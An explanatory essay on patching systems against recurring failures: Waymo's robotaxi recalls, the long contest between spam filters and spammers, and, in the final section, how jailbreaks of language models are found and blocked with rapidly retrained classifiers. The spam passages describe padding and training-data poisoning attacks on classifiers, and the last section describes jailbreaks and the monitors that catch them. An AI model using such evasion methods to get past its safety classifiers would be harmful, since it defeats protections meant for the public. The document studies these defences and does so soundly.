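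The falling rates are what one would expect if engineers removed common faults early, as in IBM's software. The rates do not show whether each fix covered one junction or a thousand, and a team that had removed every common fault could still have all of the many rare ones left to fix.

Under California's testing programme, companies reported disengagements once a year and collisions within ten days. Disengagement reports, which count takeovers by a driver, were bound to lose their purpose as testing gave way to service, because a driverless car has no driver to take over. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing them with reports on failures of the driving system. It also proposed collecting data on stalled cars and hard braking. Since July 2026, state law has also allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

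### How Waymo's cars came to pull away from school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

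NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software had long included features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

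The update created a new fault through the interaction of two parts, neither of which had caused this trouble by itself. Such entanglement between components makes any change to a large system risky. The fault was not a long-tail failure in the usual sense, since school buses are common and cars running the previous release had not shown this behaviour. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling on failure rates does not account for the possibility that an update introduces a new fault.

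Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal schedule. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the eight weeks between the first known event and the last update, there were 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

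Waymo decided on 2 December to conduct a recall and filed it on 10 December. This type of recall is a formal safety-defect filing, and no car had to go to a garage. The company owned all 3,067 vehicles and had already updated them.

Waymo's main change reversed a priority so that its cars would stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out, even if that meant being in another vehicle's way. Waymo also made other, unspecified improvements to how its cars behaved around school buses. The main change addressed the cause that the engineers had found, so it applied beyond the particular places and buses in the reports. But as described, it covered only stops for school buses. If the feature for priority vehicles could also override other duties to stay stopped, this change would not have fixed those cases.

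### Violations after the hotfix

On 24 November, a week after the last update, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, e-mailed Waymo about 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Topka asked whether it had done so. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have involved cars still waiting for the hotfix, but all the cars had it by 1 December.

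Austin's school district then supplied school buses so that Waymo could collect data on them. Koopman cited the district as having tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars. Violations continued into the new year.

The NTSB investigated one of them in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the fleet's cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, a fourth car passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still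 out. The vehicle behind the Waymo car then passed the bus too.

That morning, the car's software worked as it was supposed to after the recall until the answer arrived. It stopped the car, kept it in place and requested help. The violation happened because a person gave a mistaken answer and the design let that answer outweigh the reason the car had stopped. A camera on the bus would record the same offence as in October, although the cause was different.

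Passing a stopped school bus can have several causes, so it is not a single failure class. An illegal pass after November could mean that the new priority did not always take effect, that the car failed to recognise the bus, that a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, or that a later release introduced another fault. Only the first would show that the hotfix itself had failed. The danger to a child crossing the road is the same in every case, so a company that promises to stop for school buses has to remove every cause.

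### Counting before and after

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. A recall query is a formal review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate, and it can lead to a further recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo's date for completing the fix. The agency now wants to know what caused them.

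Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked, because the later period was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo had patched every car, while about eight months of school passed between the last update and the opening of the query. With the same number of cars and no fix, about 80% of the incidents would have come in the later period. If the fix had prevented 70% of the incidents in that period, it would still have accounted for about 55% of the total.

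Fleet growth has the same effect. Waymo's recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and one in November 2026 covered 4,488. The two filings may not cover the same types of car, but the fleet evidently grew. If the cars drove a quarter more miles on average in the later period, even a fix that removed 75% of the problem would be followed by 56% as many incidents as before.

That calculation assumes that NHTSA's count runs up to November 2026. The agency drew the incidents from the evaluation it opened in October 2025. If most of that evidence dates from last winter, the period after the hotfix was much shorter, and the same majority would suggest that the hotfix did little. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

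The public totals are also almost no help in judging the hotfix, though they do show how serious the original fault was. Claims Journal reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The 19 Austin violations were already in Topka's e-mail a week after the update, so most of them must have happened before the hotfix was complete.

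The number of known violations also depends on how closely school buses are monitored. According to School Transportation News, Austin installed cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024. The school district in Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents. Waymo's cars may have committed fewer violations there, or fewer buses may have had cameras to record them.

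Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements around school buses and "received no citations since March". If this is correct, the rate of citations fell by at least nine-tenths. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the original fault over 50 days in the autumn of 2025. There were about four and a half months of school from the end of March to early November 2026, which would have produced around 32 citations at the old pace. When a count is zero, the usual upper limit on the expected number is three, because the chance of seeing none is then e^(−3), or about 5%. Three is about 9% of 32.

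The calculation is valid only if police kept issuing citations as readily as before and the cars kept meeting school buses as often. A citation can also arrive long after the offence. Still, Waymo's reply and NHTSA's finding could both be true. The hotfix may have removed one cause in November, leaving others that Waymo dealt with over the winter. In that case, patching would have worked eventually, but only after several rounds, while children were still getting on and off buses.

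### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo responded much faster to a flooded road because it did not wait for better software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from higher-speed roads where flooding was likely. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles.

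This interim remedy reduces the danger but doesn't make a car stop for deep water. It depends on forecasting where water will collect, so it could fail if a water main burst on a dry day. These filings don't include a final remedy for flooded roads. Waymo said in its May filing that it was still developing one, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended filing describing it. Transport Topics quoted Waymo as saying that it was working on additional software safeguards.

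The freeway recall has a longer history, with several rounds of fixes. On 11 April, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars better able to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

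NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these failures to cars not recognising the construction zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The final remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It reached all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and expanded the help that remote assistants could give. Its cars had begun returning to freeways on 25 June.

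By late November, Waymo was again recalling cars over freeway driving. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix and was again keeping its cars off freeways. If these entries came after June, the earlier remedy did not prevent them. A crash can close a lane where there is no construction, so software that recognises construction zones could still miss closures with other causes.

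The counts also show that failures cluster when every car runs the same software. Seven Waymo cars misread the same cones on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. The 13 events in the June recall probably came from only a few closures that several cars encountered, so the number of events is a poor guide to the number of faults. A single rare closure can also do more harm than calculations based on independent failures suggest.

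Waymo filed another recall at the same time because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This resembles the school-bus fault, in which a car also stopped correctly and then moved too soon. The two faults may have different causes, but an engineer who treated the school-bus fault as one example of "leaving a required stop too early" would have had a reason to test police signals a year earlier.

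In several of these cases the car detected the bus or the water and stopped or slowed for it, but then did the wrong thing. More pictures of school buses or floods would not necessarily correct such an error, because the fault lay in how the software weighed competing considerations. Reordering two priorities fixes the conflict engineers know about but leaves other pairs of priorities unchanged.

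### Waymo's crash record

Even so, Waymo's crash record appears much better than that of human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions Waymo's claim of a 92% reduction in accidents involving pedestrians. A 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo gives the same figure for crashes that injured pedestrians. It compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and also found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. BGR adds that the technology site Ars Technica examined Waymo's reported crashes and attributed the vast majority to human drivers.

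A difference of that size is hard to explain away, even though the company produced the estimates. Still, it is difficult to compare Waymo's crash rate fairly with that of human drivers. Police records miss many minor human crashes, while Waymo must report its own, which would tend to make Waymo look worse. But Waymo decides where and when its cars drive. After the San Antonio flood, it kept them away from risky roads in heavy rain, while people still drove there. Such a restriction lowers the fleet's crash rate without making the cars better at handling floods.

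By July 2025, Waymo had also driven too few miles to show much about its death rate. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about one death over the same distance. With so few expected deaths, nobody could reliably tell whether Waymo's rate was half the human rate or double it.

A crash rate also mixes many versions of the software. The release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles, and caused no collisions, so the fault does not show up in the crash statistics. The 12 citations work out to about one per 1.5 million miles across the fleet, which is too rare to notice in an average but still enough to worry a school district. Koopman considers an event that could have caused severe harm a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, because a growing fleet cannot rely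 on luck.

Human drivers pass school buses too. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, five were ordinary passenger cars, and four of those passed while the Waymo car was waiting. Before deciding on its recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people commit the same offence. The comparison is fair, but it does not excuse a known fault, because a software fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, is present in thousands of cars and Waymo can remove it from all of them.

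Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation. A general crash rate cannot show whether a careful person would have driven more slowly past that school at drop-off time.

### End-to-end learning and remote assistance

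If separate fixes keep missing the next variant of a failure, a broader method might cover more variants at once, such as end-to-end learning of the whole driving task. In principle, a correction could then apply to situations that engineers had not identified, and there would be fewer hand-set priorities that could conflict. But Koopman suggested that this approach might explain why the Austin data did not help.

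Waymo's account of the original fault does not fit that suggestion well. It describes a conflict between a prediction method and a separate feature for priority vehicles. Engineers who could tell the two apart found the conflict and released a fix within weeks, which is an advantage of building a system from distinguishable parts. Koopman could still be right about the later violations, because they may have had other causes and a company can train separate parts together. Even so, the case gives little support to the idea that end-to-end learning would have made the repair easier. A method such as Mobileye's, which searches for whole scenarios and trains on the worst of them, would at least let engineers check whether a correction also worked in other scenarios.

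Remote assistance is another kind of general fix, because a person can make sense of a scene that no training data covered. Koopman considers it essential, and describes current robotaxi services as hybrids in which a computer does most of the driving and people handle decisions when the computer's confidence is low. For this to be safe, he argues, the car has to recognize when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the situation, have enough time and control to resolve it, and seldom make mistakes.

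The hardest part of remote assistance is getting the car to request help when it needs it, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A car that does not recognise a construction zone will not request help with it. The remote assistant may also need more than live video to understand the scene. In Koopman's example, the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, and the assistant would see it only by reviewing the earlier recording.

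On 12 January the Austin car asked for help, but the arrangement failed because the assistant made a mistake. Such mistakes increase with the number of questions. Suppose a fleet asks about 1,000 stopped school buses a month and assistants are wrong 1% of the time. If every mistake leads to an illegal pass, there will be ten illegal passes a month, or 20 if the fleet doubles. Better driving software reduces that number only if it lets the cars ask less often or check the answers they receive.

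A general fix for such errors could favor waiting, because leaving too early can kill a child, while waiting too long behind a school bus annoys other drivers. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that tells a stopped car to pass a possible school bus, or it could keep the car still until the bus moves or folds in its stop arm. Either rule would also catch some mistakes by the software, whatever their cause, but the rules would block some traffic and require more staff.

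Staffing becomes harder when many cars need help at once. Koopman asks whether companies have enough assistants for a sudden surge in calls, such as during a power cut. The freeway incidents suggest that much smaller events could also cause a surge. If the seven cars in the Bay Area had all recognised the cones as a problem and called for help, their calls might have arrived together, and a company that staffs for the average day would then have had too few assistants.

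## What did spam filters gain from chasing each new trick?

Spammers study the filters they face, and they and the filter makers have been reacting to each other since the 1990s. Archives hold millions of spam messages from this period, so spam provides an unusually long record of what happens when people keep patching a system against adaptive attackers.

### From hand-written rules to learned filters

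The earliest filters were small programs that people wrote to delete the spam they received. Brian Hayes's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007) gives the example of a rule that rejects any message with "Free softwares!!" in its subject line. This special-case patch fails when a spammer changes one word and offers "Cheap softwares!!" instead.

Such rules still caught a lot of spam at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages marked as spam). He then spent about six months writing more rules, but the last few per cent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

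SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, made rules less brittle by giving each one a score. It adds up the scores of the rules a message matches and labels the message spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5, so one suspicious feature is no longer enough. But people still have to write the rules, and spammers can avoid them in many ways just by changing spellings. By one count that Hayes cites, swapping the letters of "Viagra" for similar characters gives 62,424 spellings.

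Hayes read about 10,000 of his own spam messages and found 113 spellings of "Viagra". Most variants arrived in batches, and the plain spelling was the most common, though he had expected to find programs that invented a new spelling for every message. He inferred that a few individuals sent most of the pill adverts. Because spammers used very few of the possible tricks, filter makers could keep up with them for a while.

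Blocklists refuse all mail from internet addresses that have sent spam, whatever its wording. In the mid-2000s, most lists were about an hour behind, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour, then moved to another. Others rented virus-infected computers for as little as $3 per machine per month. Blocklists also refused mail from innocent senders who had inherited a blocked address or shared one with a spammer.

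Learned filters replaced the list of tricks with a collection of examples. Two research groups presented such filters at a conference in 1998. According to Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the more effective one caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, no better than a few good rules. Graham's own filter, trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives. It also picked up signs of spam that he would never have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text. Graham trained and tested this filter only on his own mail. He saw training on one person's mail as an advantage, because a spammer cannot tune a message to pass thousands of different filters.

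### How a filter adds up words

Graham's filter was a variety of naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It counts how often a word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. For a new message, it calculates

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

where the sum runs over the words in the message. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. That is plainly false, but the filter works well anyway.

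Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the logarithms are base 10. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.1% | +2 |
| free | 20% | 2% | +1 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | −1 |
| attached | 1% | 10% | −1 |
| Thursday | 0.5% | 5% | −1 |

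A message that says "free pills" scores 3, which means the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is spam. If the spammer adds "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" at the bottom, the score drops to 0, which means a 50% chance. A filter that blocks only messages with at least a 90% chance of being spam will let this one through, although it makes the same offer.

Suppose this padding becomes so popular that each of the three words is as common in spam as in legitimate mail. When the filter retrains on fresh messages, the words' weights become log 1, which is zero, and the padded message scores 3 again. Nobody has to identify the trick or write a rule against it. Retraining also handles odd spellings, since a word like "V1agra" rarely appears in legitimate mail and soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra".

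Retraining is therefore more general than a new rule, because it covers any trick that shows up in a message's words. But the weights still change only after spammers have sent the padded messages and somebody has labelled them. In this example, retraining also means that the word "meeting" no longer helps to protect a real message about a meeting.

### What retraining can and cannot repair

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well padding worked against filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. A spammer who knew nothing about the filter had to add about 112 well-chosen words to each message to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 29 words, but finding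 them took about 62,000 tests.

Lowd and Meek also tested a maximum-entropy filter, which sets all its weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. It missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under ordinary conditions, so an ordinary test would have favoured it, but it was easier to beat. Nine well-chosen words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past it. Its accuracy came partly from giving some words very large weights, which an attacker who finds those words can exploit.

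Padding cut the amount of spam that two filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%, but both recovered almost completely when Lowd and Meek added padded spam to the training data. Any remaining loss was at most 0.15%, and in most cases the retrained filters blocked slightly more spam than before the attack. Lowd and Meek did not test what happens when a spammer compiles a new word list against the retrained filter. They "assume (and hope!)" that filter makers can retrain faster than spammers can do that.

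Retraining also gives attackers a way to damage the filter, because spammers write much of its training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which spam full of common words made filters treat those words as signs of spam. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. Blaine Nelson and his colleagues found that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another open-source filter, unusable. One of their two defences significantly reduced the damage.

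A filter that nobody retrains gets worse, though perhaps more slowly than its makers feared. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested one filter on two people's mail and measured how often it ranked a random legitimate message as more suspicious than a random spam message. For one person, this error was 0.02% after training on the previous month's mail and 0.2% with mail about six months old. For the other, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

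When they combined new spam with old legitimate mail, the filter unexpectedly began to reject large numbers of legitimate messages. It had learned to use dates and other clues to tell new messages from old ones. The problem largely disappeared once they removed those clues. A developer who adds a batch of recent failures to an old training set risks the same mistake, since the batch may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the failure.

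### Tricks that died and tricks that lasted

Hotmail's records from 2003 and 2004 show how spammers responded when filter makers targeted particular tricks. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced letters with numeric codes that a mail program displays as letters. Legitimate mail hardly ever does this, so the encoding was easy to detect. Hotmail and others began detecting it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible formatting marks rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of which were hard to detect.

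The narrow fix eliminated one trick, but spammers had as much reason as before to find another. A single test covered every use of letter codes but not every way of splitting a word, because word splitting had many more close variants.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues made a longer comparison in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran six versions of SpamAssassin released between 2002 and 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages that trap addresses collected between 1998 and 2010. They used only rules about a message's content and form because they could not reconstruct old blocklists. For each version, they counted how many of its new rules an average message matched in each year.

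The new rules in each release matched fewer messages after the release date, except for the rules from 2009, which were too recent to judge. The January 2007 release recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the most of the six releases, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that spammers notice when filters detect their tactics.

Spammers' reactions to filters probably explain part of the decline in a trick after a rule targets it, but some decline would occur even if no spammer ever looked at a filter. Maintainers write rules for whatever is common at the time, and spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, tracked words in one archive week by week through 2002. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in one week in spring with a well-known money-transfer scam, and "Christmas"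 surged late in the year. Rules against those words would have seemed to succeed a few weeks later even if they had no effect.

Guerra and colleagues' list of individual techniques is more informative, because some of them became more common after SpamAssassin began to look for them.

| Feature that the rule detects | Share of spam before the rule | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Badly faked message ID from Microsoft Outlook | 23% | 1% |
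| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer has a changeable address, typical of home connections | 1% | 7% |

Most of the techniques that disappeared were careless mistakes or habits that spammers could correct with almost no effort. Half of the ten lasting techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one. A spammer who rents infected home computers can easily stop writing in capitals, but making those computers look like a company's mail server is hard. If this explanation is right, the rules that stayed useful detected something spammers needed, and the others mostly led spammers to write tidier messages.

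SpamAssassin's maintainers removed old rules as well as adding new ones. The six releases introduced about 1,740 rules, of which only 475 remained in 2009. Dropping an old rule saves effort but may allow an old trick to work again. In 2010 a style of spam from 2006 seemed to be returning, and Guerra and colleagues suspected spammers had noticed that the newest release was worse at detecting it. They recommend running old and new filters together. Even in 2010, an older release was better than the newest at recognising about 40% of the spam.

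*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, extended the record to mid-2013, using 5.1 million messages from the same archive. The leading topic changed more often after 2004 than before. On the way to the recipient, a message passed through an average of two computers in 1998 and almost eight in 2013, which makes a sender harder to trace. Wang and colleagues conclude that the spam business was becoming more sophisticated rather than dying. However, their archive contains only messages sent to trap addresses, so it records what spammers tried but not whether it worked. Spam could equally have become more elaborate because simple spam had stopped working.

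### The contest as a game

Could a filter anticipate a trick instead of waiting for examples of it? Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tried this by treating the contest as a game. In their model, the spammer gains ΔU when a blocked message gets through, and pays a cost W(x, x′) to change message x into x′. The spammer finds the cheapest change that would get past the filter and makes it only if

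W(x, x′) < ΔU.

The filter can make the same calculation. When it receives a message x′, it considers every spam message x that the spammer would have disguised as x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′.

Here A(x) is the version of x that the spammer would send. If an innocent-looking message is just what a disguised pill advert would look like, this sum is large and the filter blocks the message.

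Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages, but it missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter that anticipated the padding missed 93. Its false positives also fell from two to none, because a spammer would have disguised a borderline message, so an undisguised one was probably legitimate. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the anticipating filter missed 164.

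This is close to a general fix for padding, since it needs no examples of padded spam. But it relies on strong assumptions. Each side must know the other's costs, and the spammer must know the filter's word weights. The spammer must also always make the best possible change while believing that the filter expects no tricks, and nobody can have tampered with the training data. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the attacker unrealistic. The filter is also prepared only for the kinds of change that its designers put into the model, which don't include sending the text as a picture.

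When Dalvi and colleagues had spammers and a filter play the word-padding game repeatedly, it never settled down. Spammers used the most innocent-looking words until those words became suspicious, then dropped them. In the next round the abandoned words looked innocent again, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Real spammers may also have been rotating their tricks without making much progress. Researchers who tested filters on old and new mail in the 2000s found no material difference in how hard the two were to filter, although filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old.

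Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, stress that an attacker has to balance evading a filter against keeping the attack effective. Graham had made the same point about spam, predicting that filters would eventually force spammers to send little more than a friendly line and a link, which few people would find tempting. A filter can therefore reduce a spammer's income even from messages it fails to block.

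### Senders and banks

Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that their filter did worst when it used only the body of a message. The headers, which record how a message was made and sent, were more useful and seemed to change more slowly. Several defences build on this and make little or no use of the wording.

One approach is to track each sender's reputation, but this works only if spammers cannot impersonate reputable senders. Wang and colleagues could not use the "From" line to trace senders because it was forged in most of the spam in their archive. Three standards now make such forgery harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check against the domain's public key. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the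 domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail.

Authentication shows which domain sent a message, not whether the recipient wants it. When Microsoft's Sender ID, a relative of SPF, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and proved that their spam came from those domains. Authentication still helps indirectly, because people who impersonate a bank can no longer exploit its good reputation, and a new domain has no reputation to exploit.

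For years, senders could ignore these standards. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require them of bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail and keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. That figure measures compliance with the rule, and spammers can comply too. The limit on complaints may reduce spam more, because rewording a message does not help a sender if recipients still report it.

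Attackers also adapt to this kind of defence. Researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants and built a classifier to recognise accounts that came from the same templates. Twitter used it to suspend accounts in bulk. When the researchers bought more accounts immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended when they received them, but two weeks later the share had fallen to 50%.

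The computer scientist Stefan Savage (2013) describes a project called Click Trajectories, in which researchers looked for something spammers could not replace quickly. They followed the links in spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and software, bought some of the products and recorded every service the sellers relied on. Banks were harder to replace than web addresses, many of which cost less than a dollar in bulk. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the goods that spam advertised. The researchers found no supplier that would set up a new card-payment account in less than five days.

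They proposed that Western card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks they had identified. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* quotes their argument that such a blacklist could change faster than sellers could find new banks, "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". Sellers also had little room for extra costs. Savage's figures for a spam sales programme put profit at 16.3% of revenue, so losing a sixth of sales with no saving in costs would have wiped out the profit.

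Later research found a similar bottleneck at other banks. Damon McCoy of New York University bought 300 fake luxury items in a later project, and NYU's *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* reports that three Chinese banks handled 97% of the purchases. But the 95% figure covers only spam that sells goods by card, and spam that steals passwords or carries viruses does not need a merchant's bank. Virus Bulletin also warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Blocking payments is a general fix for one business model, and it gives spammers a reason to move to others.

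### Why email stayed usable

Language models let spammers reword messages with almost no effort. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing about half of the spam that Barracuda detected. They found that senders used it mainly to polish their messages and perhaps to try out different wordings. The sample included only messages that Barracuda had already caught, so it can't show whether AI-written spam gets through more often. The findings suggest that bad spelling is becoming weaker evidence of spam. But fluent text doesn't improve a sender's reputation or help a spammer find a bank that will process payments.

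Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, but filters have long blocked most spam. Around 2007, spam made up as much as 80% of all email, yet only a small fraction of it reached inboxes. The contest continued, however, and Hotmail found that even when a new technique worked well on years of old mail, spammers could adapt to it within a week of its release.

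This was good enough partly because a spammer has to send millions of messages to make money. That volume gives the filter plenty of examples to learn from before the campaign ends, and it means the filter can ruin the business without stopping every message. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million at best, so ten million messages would bring in at most 150 customers. A filter that blocks 99% of the messages would leave one or two.

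Providers also get fast and honest feedback. By 2007, more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers were each labelling one message a day. Spam usually annoys the person who receives it, so recipients have a good reason to report it. Spammers get feedback too, from test accounts that show them which messages arrive, but they can't see other users' reports.

Most mistakes also do little harm. A missed spam message takes up about a second of its reader's time. Blocking a legitimate message is worse, and Fawcett cites the view that losing even one important message may make a user doubt the filter. But users can recover most blocked messages from a junk folder. Sorting by hand isn't perfect either. William Yerazunis, an expert on text classification, agreed with the correct labels only 99.84% of the time when he sorted his own mail, according to American Scientist.

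Few other AI systems have all these advantages. A self-driving car encounters far fewer stopped school buses than Gmail handles spam messages, and one mistake can kill a child. Someone seeking dangerous instructions from a chatbot may need only one answer, and blocking 99% of ten million attempts would still let 100,000 succeed. A person who gets that answer wanted it, so they have no reason to report it.

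## Can jailbreaks be patched as they are found?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. AI developers can't rely on user reports the way email providers do, so they need other ways to learn about new jailbreaks. They may also have little time. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release.

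### From a report to a new filter

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in detail how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, patches jailbreaks. The company pays outside researchers who disclose jailbreaks, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and runs monitors that check conversations afterwards. These monitors act too late to stop an answer, but they can use more computing power than a filter that has to decide while the user waits. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this caused real difficulties with customers.

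Once staff have judged how serious a jailbreak is, a language model writes many variants of it, for example by applying the same trick to other forbidden requests. Engineers use these variants, along with harmless requests, to train a classifier, a separate model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though release could take days longer. The company expected to make most of these adjustments within one to ten days. An attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might require a new design, which would take weeks or months.

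Updating a classifier is quicker than retraining the main model and doesn't risk changing how that model answers other requests. But the main model remains as likely to comply as before, so any request that gets past the classifier can still succeed.

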